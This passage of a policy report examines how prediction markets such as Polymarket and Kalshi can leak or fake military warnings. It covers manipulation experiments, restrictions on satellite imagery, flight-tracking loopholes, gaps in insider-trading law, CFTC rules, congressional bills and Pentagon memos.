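The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2003 that manipulation of the Pentagon's planned exchange could create a false sense of security or "an equally false sense of alarm".

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argued by contrast that a manipulator can make prices more accurate on average. In their model, other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants. The manipulator's bets contain no information about the event, so well-informed traders can profit by betting against them. The prospect of profit encourages more informed trading.

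That mechanism is weaker for secret attacks. Few people know whether an attack is coming, and they usually aren't allowed to trade on that knowledge. Everyone else who sees a sudden purchase can't tell whether the buyer is a manipulator or an insider.

Laboratory results depend on the manipulator's incentives. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues), some traders tried to mislead people forecasting from the prices, but the forecasts did not become less accurate. Those manipulators bore their own trading losses. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) removed that restraint. Each manipulator knew the correct answer, held a third of the market's cash and earned money only by misleading forecasters.

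In a small experiment with eight ordinary traders in each session, the correlation between average prices and the best available estimates was 0.69 and 0.59 in two sessions without manipulators, but 0.02 with manipulators. Despite the experiment's size, it is relevant to a hostile state, which would have incentives similar to the manipulators' because it would care more about the deception than about its betting losses. The most successful forecasters relied on the balance of unfilled offers to buy and sell, which remained informative. Warning software might therefore do better if it tracked these offers as well as the price.

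Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a field experiment in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users bet with the site's own currency and could donate their winnings to charity. In each market, they randomly raised the price by five points, lowered it by five points or left it alone. The raised and lowered markets started ten points apart and were still about 7.5 points apart after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. Prices recovered more in markets with more traders, more trading or an independent forecast elsewhere.

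The average market in the experiment had only 27 traders, so prices in a large Polymarket contract would probably recover from manipulation faster. But a false alarm meant to distract a rival for one night doesn't have to last a week. A state may not even need to manipulate the market. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that suspicion of manipulation alone made people trust market prices less and choose worse policies.

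Traders may also try to change the outcome that settles a contract. *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds* (Bulusu, 2026) describes research that found unusual bitcoin trading just as Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts settled. According to The Cipher Brief, gamblers threatened Times of Israel reporter Emanuel Fabian in March 2026 over his report of an Iranian missile strike, which determined the outcome of a contract with more than $14 million in bets. Some demanded that he rewrite the report. A false report obtained this way could also mislead a warning system.

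There is no public evidence that any state has used false bets to plant or hide a military warning. The experts who discussed the idea with The Cipher Brief described it as a risk. But Polymarket's ledger would not show who had paid for such bets, and the bets would be easy to miss. Ibrahim and Zaki counted almost 45,000 sharp price moves with heavy one-sided trading in two years, and their method can't identify which, if any, were manipulation.

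### When the watched know they are watched

A signal is most useful when the people producing it don't know it matters. Once they know, they can suppress it before real operations and produce it at other times. Both changes push the likelihood ratio towards 1, and at 1 the signal is worthless. Software is particularly vulnerable because it learns from records made before the change. An adversary with access to similar software can also test decoys on it before using them.

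Signals that are hard to fake should stay reliable longer than those anyone can invent, such as a satellite picture. Only the United States can send B-2s across the Pacific, but it did so as a decoy in June 2025, which made that signal less reliable. The next time B-2s fly west, observers will have to consider whether they are another decoy, and that doubt will help the United States even if they aren't.

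False open signals also reach people the state does not want to deceive. Two days after the strike, Guam's government had to tell residents that the bombers reported to be heading to their island had been a ruse, according to the Marianas Business Journal. It added that Washington had acted without local input.

Deception can put the people it misleads in danger. *Trump Secretly Took C-32A Home from NATO Summit* (Greet, 2026) describes a Washington Post report that Trump boarded one of the usual presidential jets when leaving a 2026 NATO summit in Ankara, and that a catering truck then secretly took him to a smaller plane. PBS News adds that the reported reason was an Iranian assassination threat, and that journalists and some White House staff believed they were on the same plane as Trump. If the report was accurate and the threat was real, those passengers were unknowingly on the plane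 more likely to be attacked.

Decoys can mislead allied governments too. An allied warning system that counted six B-2s heading for Guam would have been as wrong as an Iranian one. Washington could prevent this by telling its allies about a decoy, but more people would then know the secret.

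## How states restrict the data and the betting

Governments can also limit open signals by restricting what companies publish and what people may bet on. In 2026 the United States asked satellite companies to hold back pictures of the Middle East, imposed sanctions on Chinese image companies, and approved a rule that will probably keep most contracts on war off American exchanges. Alternatives abroad weaken all these measures, because other countries' satellites take similar pictures and Polymarket runs its main exchange offshore.

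### Holding back satellite pictures

An American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to operate a satellite that photographs the Earth. To protect national security or meet foreign-policy needs, the department can order some licence holders to temporarily stop taking or selling pictures of an area, a power often called shutter control. Rules adopted in 2020 exempt satellites from these orders if their pictures are no better than those available from foreign companies, since customers could buy abroad instead.

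Foreign competition has also weakened a special limit on pictures of Israel. A 1996 law stops American companies from selling pictures of the country that are sharper than those available commercially elsewhere. Officials set the limit at two metres for years, but changed it to 40 centimetres in 2020 because foreign companies were already selling pictures much sharper than the old limit allowed.

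Officials can also restrict images without issuing an order. In 2001 the US government bought exclusive rights to one company's satellite pictures of Afghanistan. In 2026 it asked companies to hold pictures back during the war with Iran. According to *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), a Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Planet and Vantor agreed to limit, delay or indefinitely withhold pictures of the region. The government is their biggest customer, which gave them a strong reason to agree. The restrictions began less than two weeks into the war, and Planet kept pictures taken after 8 March off its online platform.

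These restrictions probably did little to stop Iran from finding targets. Iran's state-linked news agencies had published sharp satellite pictures of damaged American bases from the start of the war, so it clearly had other suppliers. On 27 March, 19 days after Planet's cut-off date, Iran hit an E-3 radar plane at Prince Sultan Air Base. The plane had repeatedly parked in the same spot on an unprotected taxiway, so even an old picture could have shown where to aim. Delaying pictures by several days would do more to protect a missile launcher that moves every night.

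The restrictions may have helped in other ways. An armed group with no friendly satellite operator would have had fewer pictures. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, thinks American commanders may have made empty parts of bases look occupied. Fewer public pictures would have made that harder to expose.

Journalists lost much more. To count the damage to American bases, the Post's reporters had to start with 128 pictures released by Iranian media. They checked these against coarser European images and whatever Planet pictures they could get, confirmed 109, and left out 19 because the comparison was inconclusive. They found no sign that Iran had altered any of the 128. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged.

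That count was incomplete. Iran chose which pictures to release, and Planet's images showed ten damaged structures that Iran's did not. Where the reporters had no sharp picture for comparison, they counted one structure even if the Iranian image seemed to show several. The restrictions left the American public relying largely on Iran for evidence of American losses. Experts described the damage as extensive, which US Central Command disputed without giving specifics.

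### Sanctions on Chinese companies

Washington has no licensing power over foreign satellites, so it used sanctions. The Space Review lists three Chinese companies that the State Department named in May 2026:

- Meentropy, also known as MizarVision, had published pictures of American forces.
- The Earth Eye had supplied satellite images to Iran.
- Chang Guang, which operates the Jilin satellites, had photographed American and allied bases in response to Iranian requests.

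The sanctions freeze any assets the companies have in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. Foreign banks and suppliers often avoid such companies too. That could hurt MizarVision, which has no satellites of its own and probably bought some Western images. Sanctions matter less to a company that can take its own images and sell them to customers outside the American financial system. Chang Guang was already under sanctions for supplying images to the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. If the American account is right, those sanctions didn't stop it from working for Iran.

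The case against MizarVision is also the most debatable of the three. Supplying a military with pictures on request is clearly different from journalism, but newspapers and researchers also publish labelled pictures of bases. If publication alone justifies sanctions, governments could use the same argument against people who expose their failures.

### Hiding aircraft on tracking sites

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has two programmes for aircraft operators who don't want the public to follow their flights. Under the first, Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed, an operator can ask the FAA to remove an aircraft from the flight data it shares with tracking sites, or to make those sites hide the aircraft. The second provides a temporary transponder code that the public registry doesn't link to the owner. Both mainly serve private aircraft, such as business jets.

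Neither programme stops the aircraft from broadcasting. A hobbyist's receiver picks up the signal directly, and a site that relies only on such receivers doesn't have to accept the FAA's conditions. ADS-B Exchange works this way, so it can show aircraft that other sites hide. A temporary code hides the owner's name in the registry, but someone who photographs the aircraft at take-off can match the code to the plane.

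To close this gap, governments would have to forbid people in many countries to receive or publish an unencrypted signal. Encrypting the signal would create a safety problem, because nearby aircraft use it to avoid collisions.

### Why insider-trading law fits badly

Betting on a secret raid looks like insider trading, but American law on the subject developed around company shares. Two legal analyses, by Minter and by Mitts and Ofir, examine the available laws and find problems with all of them:

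| Law | What prosecutors must show | Problem with a bet on a secret raid |
|---|---|---|
| Securities law | Insider trading in a security | The contract probably isn't a security |
| Commodities fraud rule | Deception or a breach of duty | Traders have no general duty to reveal what they know |
| Wire fraud | A scheme to get money or property by deception | Military plans may not count as property |
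| Theft of government property | Taking or converting a thing of value | The government still has the information |
| Espionage Act | Unauthorised retention or disclosure | A silent bettor may not have disclosed anything |
| STOCK Act | A government employee's use of nonpublic information to trade | The text doesn't clearly mention soldiers |

Securities law has two theories of insider trading. The classical theory covers a company insider who betrays the shareholders, while the misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court accepted in 1997, covers a trader who betrays whoever entrusted them with the information. The second theory fits a soldier who trades on secret plans well, but both apply only to securities. An investment contract generally counts as a security if the buyer expects to profit from other people's managerial work. A contract on an air strike fails that test because its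 payout depends on an event rather than managerial work.

Commodities law is more permissive than securities law because many commodities traders legitimately know more than others. A grain company, for example, can sell futures when it knows its own harvest is good. The CFTC's main fraud rule, Rule 180.1, resembles the securities rule, but it allows trading on lawfully obtained information if there is no deception. A soldier who helps plan a raid obtains the plans lawfully, so Mitts and Ofir want the CFTC to state explicitly that betting on such plans breaches the soldier's duty of confidentiality.

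The wire-fraud theory depends on whether a secret is property. In *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court accepted that a business's confidential information can be property, but in *Cleveland v. United States* it excluded purely regulatory interests. Classified plans could count as either. A 2025 appeals ruling, *United States v. Chastain*, makes prosecution harder because it requires the information to have commercial value to the party it came from. Raid plans may be valuable to a gambler, but an army doesn't sell them. The ruling is binding in Manhattan, where Gannon Van Dyke is being tried over the Maduro bets.

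Prosecutors could also try to show that a lie persuaded someone to make a deal. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that this can be fraud even if the victim suffers no net loss. But on an anonymous exchange the bettor tells the other side nothing, so it is hard to identify a lie or a person who believed it.

### The theory in the Van Dyke case

Prosecutors avoided some of these problems by leading with a ban that the STOCK Act, a law on trading by public officials, added to the Commodity Exchange Act. The ban depends on who the trader is, where the information came from and how the trader used it, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone was deceived. Of the three commodities counts, two are for misusing confidential government information and one is for fraud. Prosecutors also charged wire fraud but did not use the Espionage Act or the general law on theft of government property.

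One weak point in the STOCK Act theory is that the ban may not apply to a master sergeant. The act's financial disclosure rules cover generals and admirals but not lower ranks, which could mean that Congress deliberately left other soldiers out or that it considered the military covered. No court had decided the question when Minter wrote in May.

The other is whether a Polymarket contract is a swap, since the ban covers trading in futures, options and swaps. Prediction markets and state gambling authorities are arguing over the same definition in other cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. A government employee who traded oil futures on secret plans could not use this defence, because nobody disputes that those are futures.

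These charges are about using information for gain and don't address the danger that a bet could warn the target. Courts have not seriously considered whether moving a public price counts as communicating a secret under the Espionage Act, and it would be difficult to convince a jury that a gambler was communicating with anyone.

### The regulator's rule on war contracts

The CFTC has had the power to block contracts on war for years but has rarely tried to use it. Since 2000, exchanges have been able to list a new contract without prior approval by certifying that it is legal. In 2010 Congress let the agency block contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and illegal activity if they are against the public interest, and the agency then adopted a rule banning all five. But the rule did not define the categories, and the law firm Cahill (2026) notes that nearly every attempt to apply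 it has led to a dispute. The agency blocked Kalshi's election contracts in 2023, but a federal court overturned the decision the next year. Minter found that the agency had never used the power against contracts on war, terrorism or assassination.

In June 2026 the CFTC proposed a clearer procedure in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The agency argued in the proposal that contracts on terrorism, assassination or war create "extraordinary information leakage risks" and perverse incentives that outweigh the contracts' value as information, according to Small Wars Journal's *After insider bets on Venezuela and other military action* (2026).

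The CFTC has approved the final rule, as EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reported on 4 December. It takes effect 60 days after official publication, so not before February 2027. The rule bans no contracts automatically, but the agency expects to find that contracts settling directly on terrorism, assassination or war are against the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases.

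A review must begin within 10 days of a contract's listing. The agency sends the exchange its written concerns by day 15, the exchange has two chances to respond, and the commission can issue a final order by day 90. If it issues no order, the contract may stay on the exchange. Nechepurenko found that the military events people bet on often happen within days of the start of trading. If trading continues during a review, many of these contracts will pay out before the commission decides. The rule will therefore work mainly by discouraging exchanges from listing them.

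The rule may also miss contracts that don't mention war. Almost all the money in the Van Dyke case was on whether Maduro would be out of power by 31 January. That contract would have paid out if Maduro had resigned, so it did not settle directly on a military attack. An exchange might argue that the rule doesn't cover it, although a soldier who knew about the raid could profit from it.

The rule's greater limitation is that it covers only exchanges the CFTC supervises. In June, users of the regulated exchange Kalshi had bet $126,746 on whether the United States would take control of any part of Canada. Polymarket's users had bet $3.7 million, about 29 times as much, on an American attack on Cuba. The two events aren't equally plausible, so the ratio is only a rough sign of where people bet on war.

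The agency will also get more data. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Data Reporting for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) describes a separate rule of 23 November, whose guidebook has a section on a "Customer Account Reference". The name suggests that exchanges will have to label trades so that investigators can follow one customer, but the announcement gave no details.

### Bills in Congress

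Congress could go further than the CFTC, and members have introduced several bills. Some would restrict the people who bet and others the contracts:

| Bill | Main provision | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 7004, Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act | Bans government officials and staff from betting on government action if they have, or could get, relevant nonpublic information | Doesn't cover foreign insiders |
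| H.R. 8076, PREDICT Act | Bans members of Congress, their families and senior officials from betting on political acts | In the military, covers only generals and admirals |
| S. 4035, DEATH BETS Act | Bans contracts on terrorism, assassination, war or anyone's death | Covers only regulated exchanges |
| H.R. 7955, BETS OFF Act | Bans contracts on those subjects and on government actions whose outcome someone knows or controls, and blocks payments to illegal platforms | Cryptocurrency payments are harder to block |

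Mitts and Ofir doubt that H.R. 7004 would have prevented the known cases. Military personnel who traded on the raid in Venezuela or the strikes on Iran were already subject to other laws, and some of the people who bet on Iran may have been foreigners. The PREDICT Act would not cover a master sergeant. Minter still thinks the bills aimed at officials are more likely to pass than those that ban contracts, because they have more Republican support and don't affect the rest of the industry.

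All were still pending when Small Wars Journal reviewed them in June. French Hill, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, had said existing regulations were sufficient.

Congress could also restrict betting through the annual defence authorisation bill. A House committee's draft would direct the defence secretary to ban military and civilian staff with access to nonpublic information from using prediction markets. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, so the two chambers still had to agree on a text.

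### Memos from the White House and the Pentagon

On 24 March 2026 the White House Management Office warned staff in a memo not to use nonpublic information to bet on prediction markets. Officials called the memo preventive and said they had no evidence that anyone had done so. The memo came the day after the large oil trades that preceded Trump's announcement on Iran.

After Van Dyke's arrest, Representative Eugene Vindman and 15 other members of Congress, one of them a Republican, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a stricter rule forbidding all military and civilian personnel to bet on any national-security topic. They warned in their letter that bets in the hours before an operation could alert the enemy (Office of Congressman Eugene Vindman, *Vindman Leads Bipartisan Effort*, 2026).

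Hegseth's narrower memo of October 2026 forbids bets that use nonpublic information, whether or not it is classified, according to CBS News' *Hegseth bans DoD personnel from using nonpublic info to bet* (2026). Hegseth warned that hostile intelligence services can track bets by American personnel to anticipate the movements, targets and timing of operations, according to the Military Times report *Pentagon cautions personnel against betting using insider information* (Stassis, 2026). Betting can also distort decisions, according to the memo as reported by ABC News, because a logistics officer who has bet on a strike date has a personal interest in that date. Violators can face administrative punishment or criminal charges.

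Vindman's version would be easier to enforce because it would ban all national-security bets, so an investigator would only have to show that a soldier placed one. Under Hegseth's rule, the investigator also has to show that the soldier used nonpublic information, and the soldier can claim to have followed tanker flights on a public website. Vindman's ban would also stop harmless bets by people who know nothing secret, but that seems a small sacrifice to ask of people who already accept many limits on what they say and do.

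### Israel and other countries

Israel has charged a reservist and a civilian over bets on its June 2025 strikes on Iran. Mitts and Ofir see the prosecution as close to the theory they recommend for American law, under which an insider is liable for breaching a duty of confidentiality even if the betting contract isn't a security. The case may also be simpler because, if the reservist gave secrets to the civilian, a court can punish that disclosure under ordinary secrecy law without deciding what kind of financial product a bet is.

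Other governments have mostly treated prediction markets as a gambling problem. France, Switzerland and Singapore, for example, have restricted access to Polymarket because it had no gambling licence. This may reduce betting by their residents, but it does not stop an official from betting through a foreign connection. A joint operation is especially hard to protect, because every government involved has insiders and no single country's betting law covers them all.

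### What the platforms changed

Kalshi and Polymarket have both tightened their rules since the Maduro case, at least in public. In April, Kalshi fined and suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own elections. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that Kalshi planned to make people who bet on sensitive subjects, including national security, disclose their employers. An insider could lie on the form, but prosecutors might then be able to use the lie as the deception that a wire-fraud charge requires.

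In April, Polymarket removed a contract on whether rescuers would find an American pilot shot down over Iran, after criticism from Representative Seth Moulton. Moulton counted 219 other war-related bets on the platform at the time, according to the Project On Government Oversight's analysis *Prediction Markets Are a National Security Risk*. In May, Polymarket's chief legal officer said the company had referred nearly 100 cases to American law enforcement.

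Neither step changes how Polymarket's main exchange works. The company paid a $1.4 million penalty in 2022 and agreed to stop offering Americans contracts that broke US rules. It now has a regulated American branch that checks identities, but POGO notes that the offshore exchange still doesn't check them. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, told CBS in 2025 that it was good for people with an edge to come to the market, but that the company had to set clear limits. These aims are in tension because informed traders make prices more accurate.

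### What a ban would lose

Robin Hanson, an economist who helped develop the idea behind the exchange that the Pentagon cancelled in 2003, opposes bans on national-security contracts. He argues that the contracts can reveal threats and save lives, and compares restricting them to restricting what journalists may write about.

The evidence supports part of this argument. Polymarket prices contain useful information about whether an attack will happen, which aid workers, shipping companies and residents of threatened cities would lose under a ban. But the prices seldom reveal the date in time. Knowing the date would save the most lives on the night of an attack, and it is also the detail governments most want to keep secret.

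The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) supports a ban on all contracts about military matters. It fears leaks, but also that people involved in an operation could change their decisions to win a bet. Better surveillance would catch some of them afterwards, but it would not remove the temptation. That risk seems a stronger reason for a ban than the claim that enemies can learn secrets from the prices, since no public case shows a government acting on such prices.

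The main practical objection to banning these bets on regulated exchanges is that bettors can move offshore. Kalshi's checks kept Van Dyke out, and he then allegedly used a VPN to reach Polymarket's unregulated exchange. A ban would leave that route open and push more customers towards platforms that keep fewer records. Polymarket cooperated with investigators, but another offshore platform might not have.

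A ban could still reduce the profits from leaked secrets. Insiders can win only what other people bet, so there would be less to win if most ordinary gamblers stopped betting. The effect would depend on how many of them moved to offshore markets instead.

### Identity checks and delayed trades

Identity checks on every exchange would help prosecutors more than a ban that covers only regulated exchanges. The checks would link each bet to a name, and the prospect of being caught should deter some insiders. Mitts and Ofir propose registration and surveillance for any platform that serves Americans, wherever it is based. This would be hard to enforce against a company with no American business to lose. Insiders could also get around identity checks by betting through a friend or relative.

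Minter would focus on the people who hold secrets. He proposes that Congress explicitly apply the STOCK Act to service members, that secrecy agreements forbid trading on classified information, and that people with security clearances report significant prediction-market positions. Clearance reviews look mainly for debts and unexplained wealth, so an insider with modest winnings may appear financially healthy. Collecting more data on employees' investments would raise privacy questions, which Minter thinks Congress should settle. An insider willing to break the law may also not report the bet, but investigators could then prove a reporting violation without showing what the person knew.

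None of these measures hides the signal from a foreign government. An exchange could try to hide it by publishing individual trades a day late. Bots could then no longer copy a suspected insider within minutes, but journalists and prosecutors would eventually get the full record. In the case of the February 2026 strikes on Iran, the delay would have hidden who was buying in the hour before the strikes until the attack was under way. Polymarket would have to change how it settles trades, because its blockchain makes them public almost immediately.

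Delaying the publication of trades would withhold little from a foreign intelligence service. People need to see a current price to trade, and that price would still rise when insiders bought. Fan and colleagues found that knowing who had bought added practically nothing to the information in the price. An exchange could suspend trading when it noticed suspicious purchases, but suddenly suspending a contract on an air strike would also be a warning.
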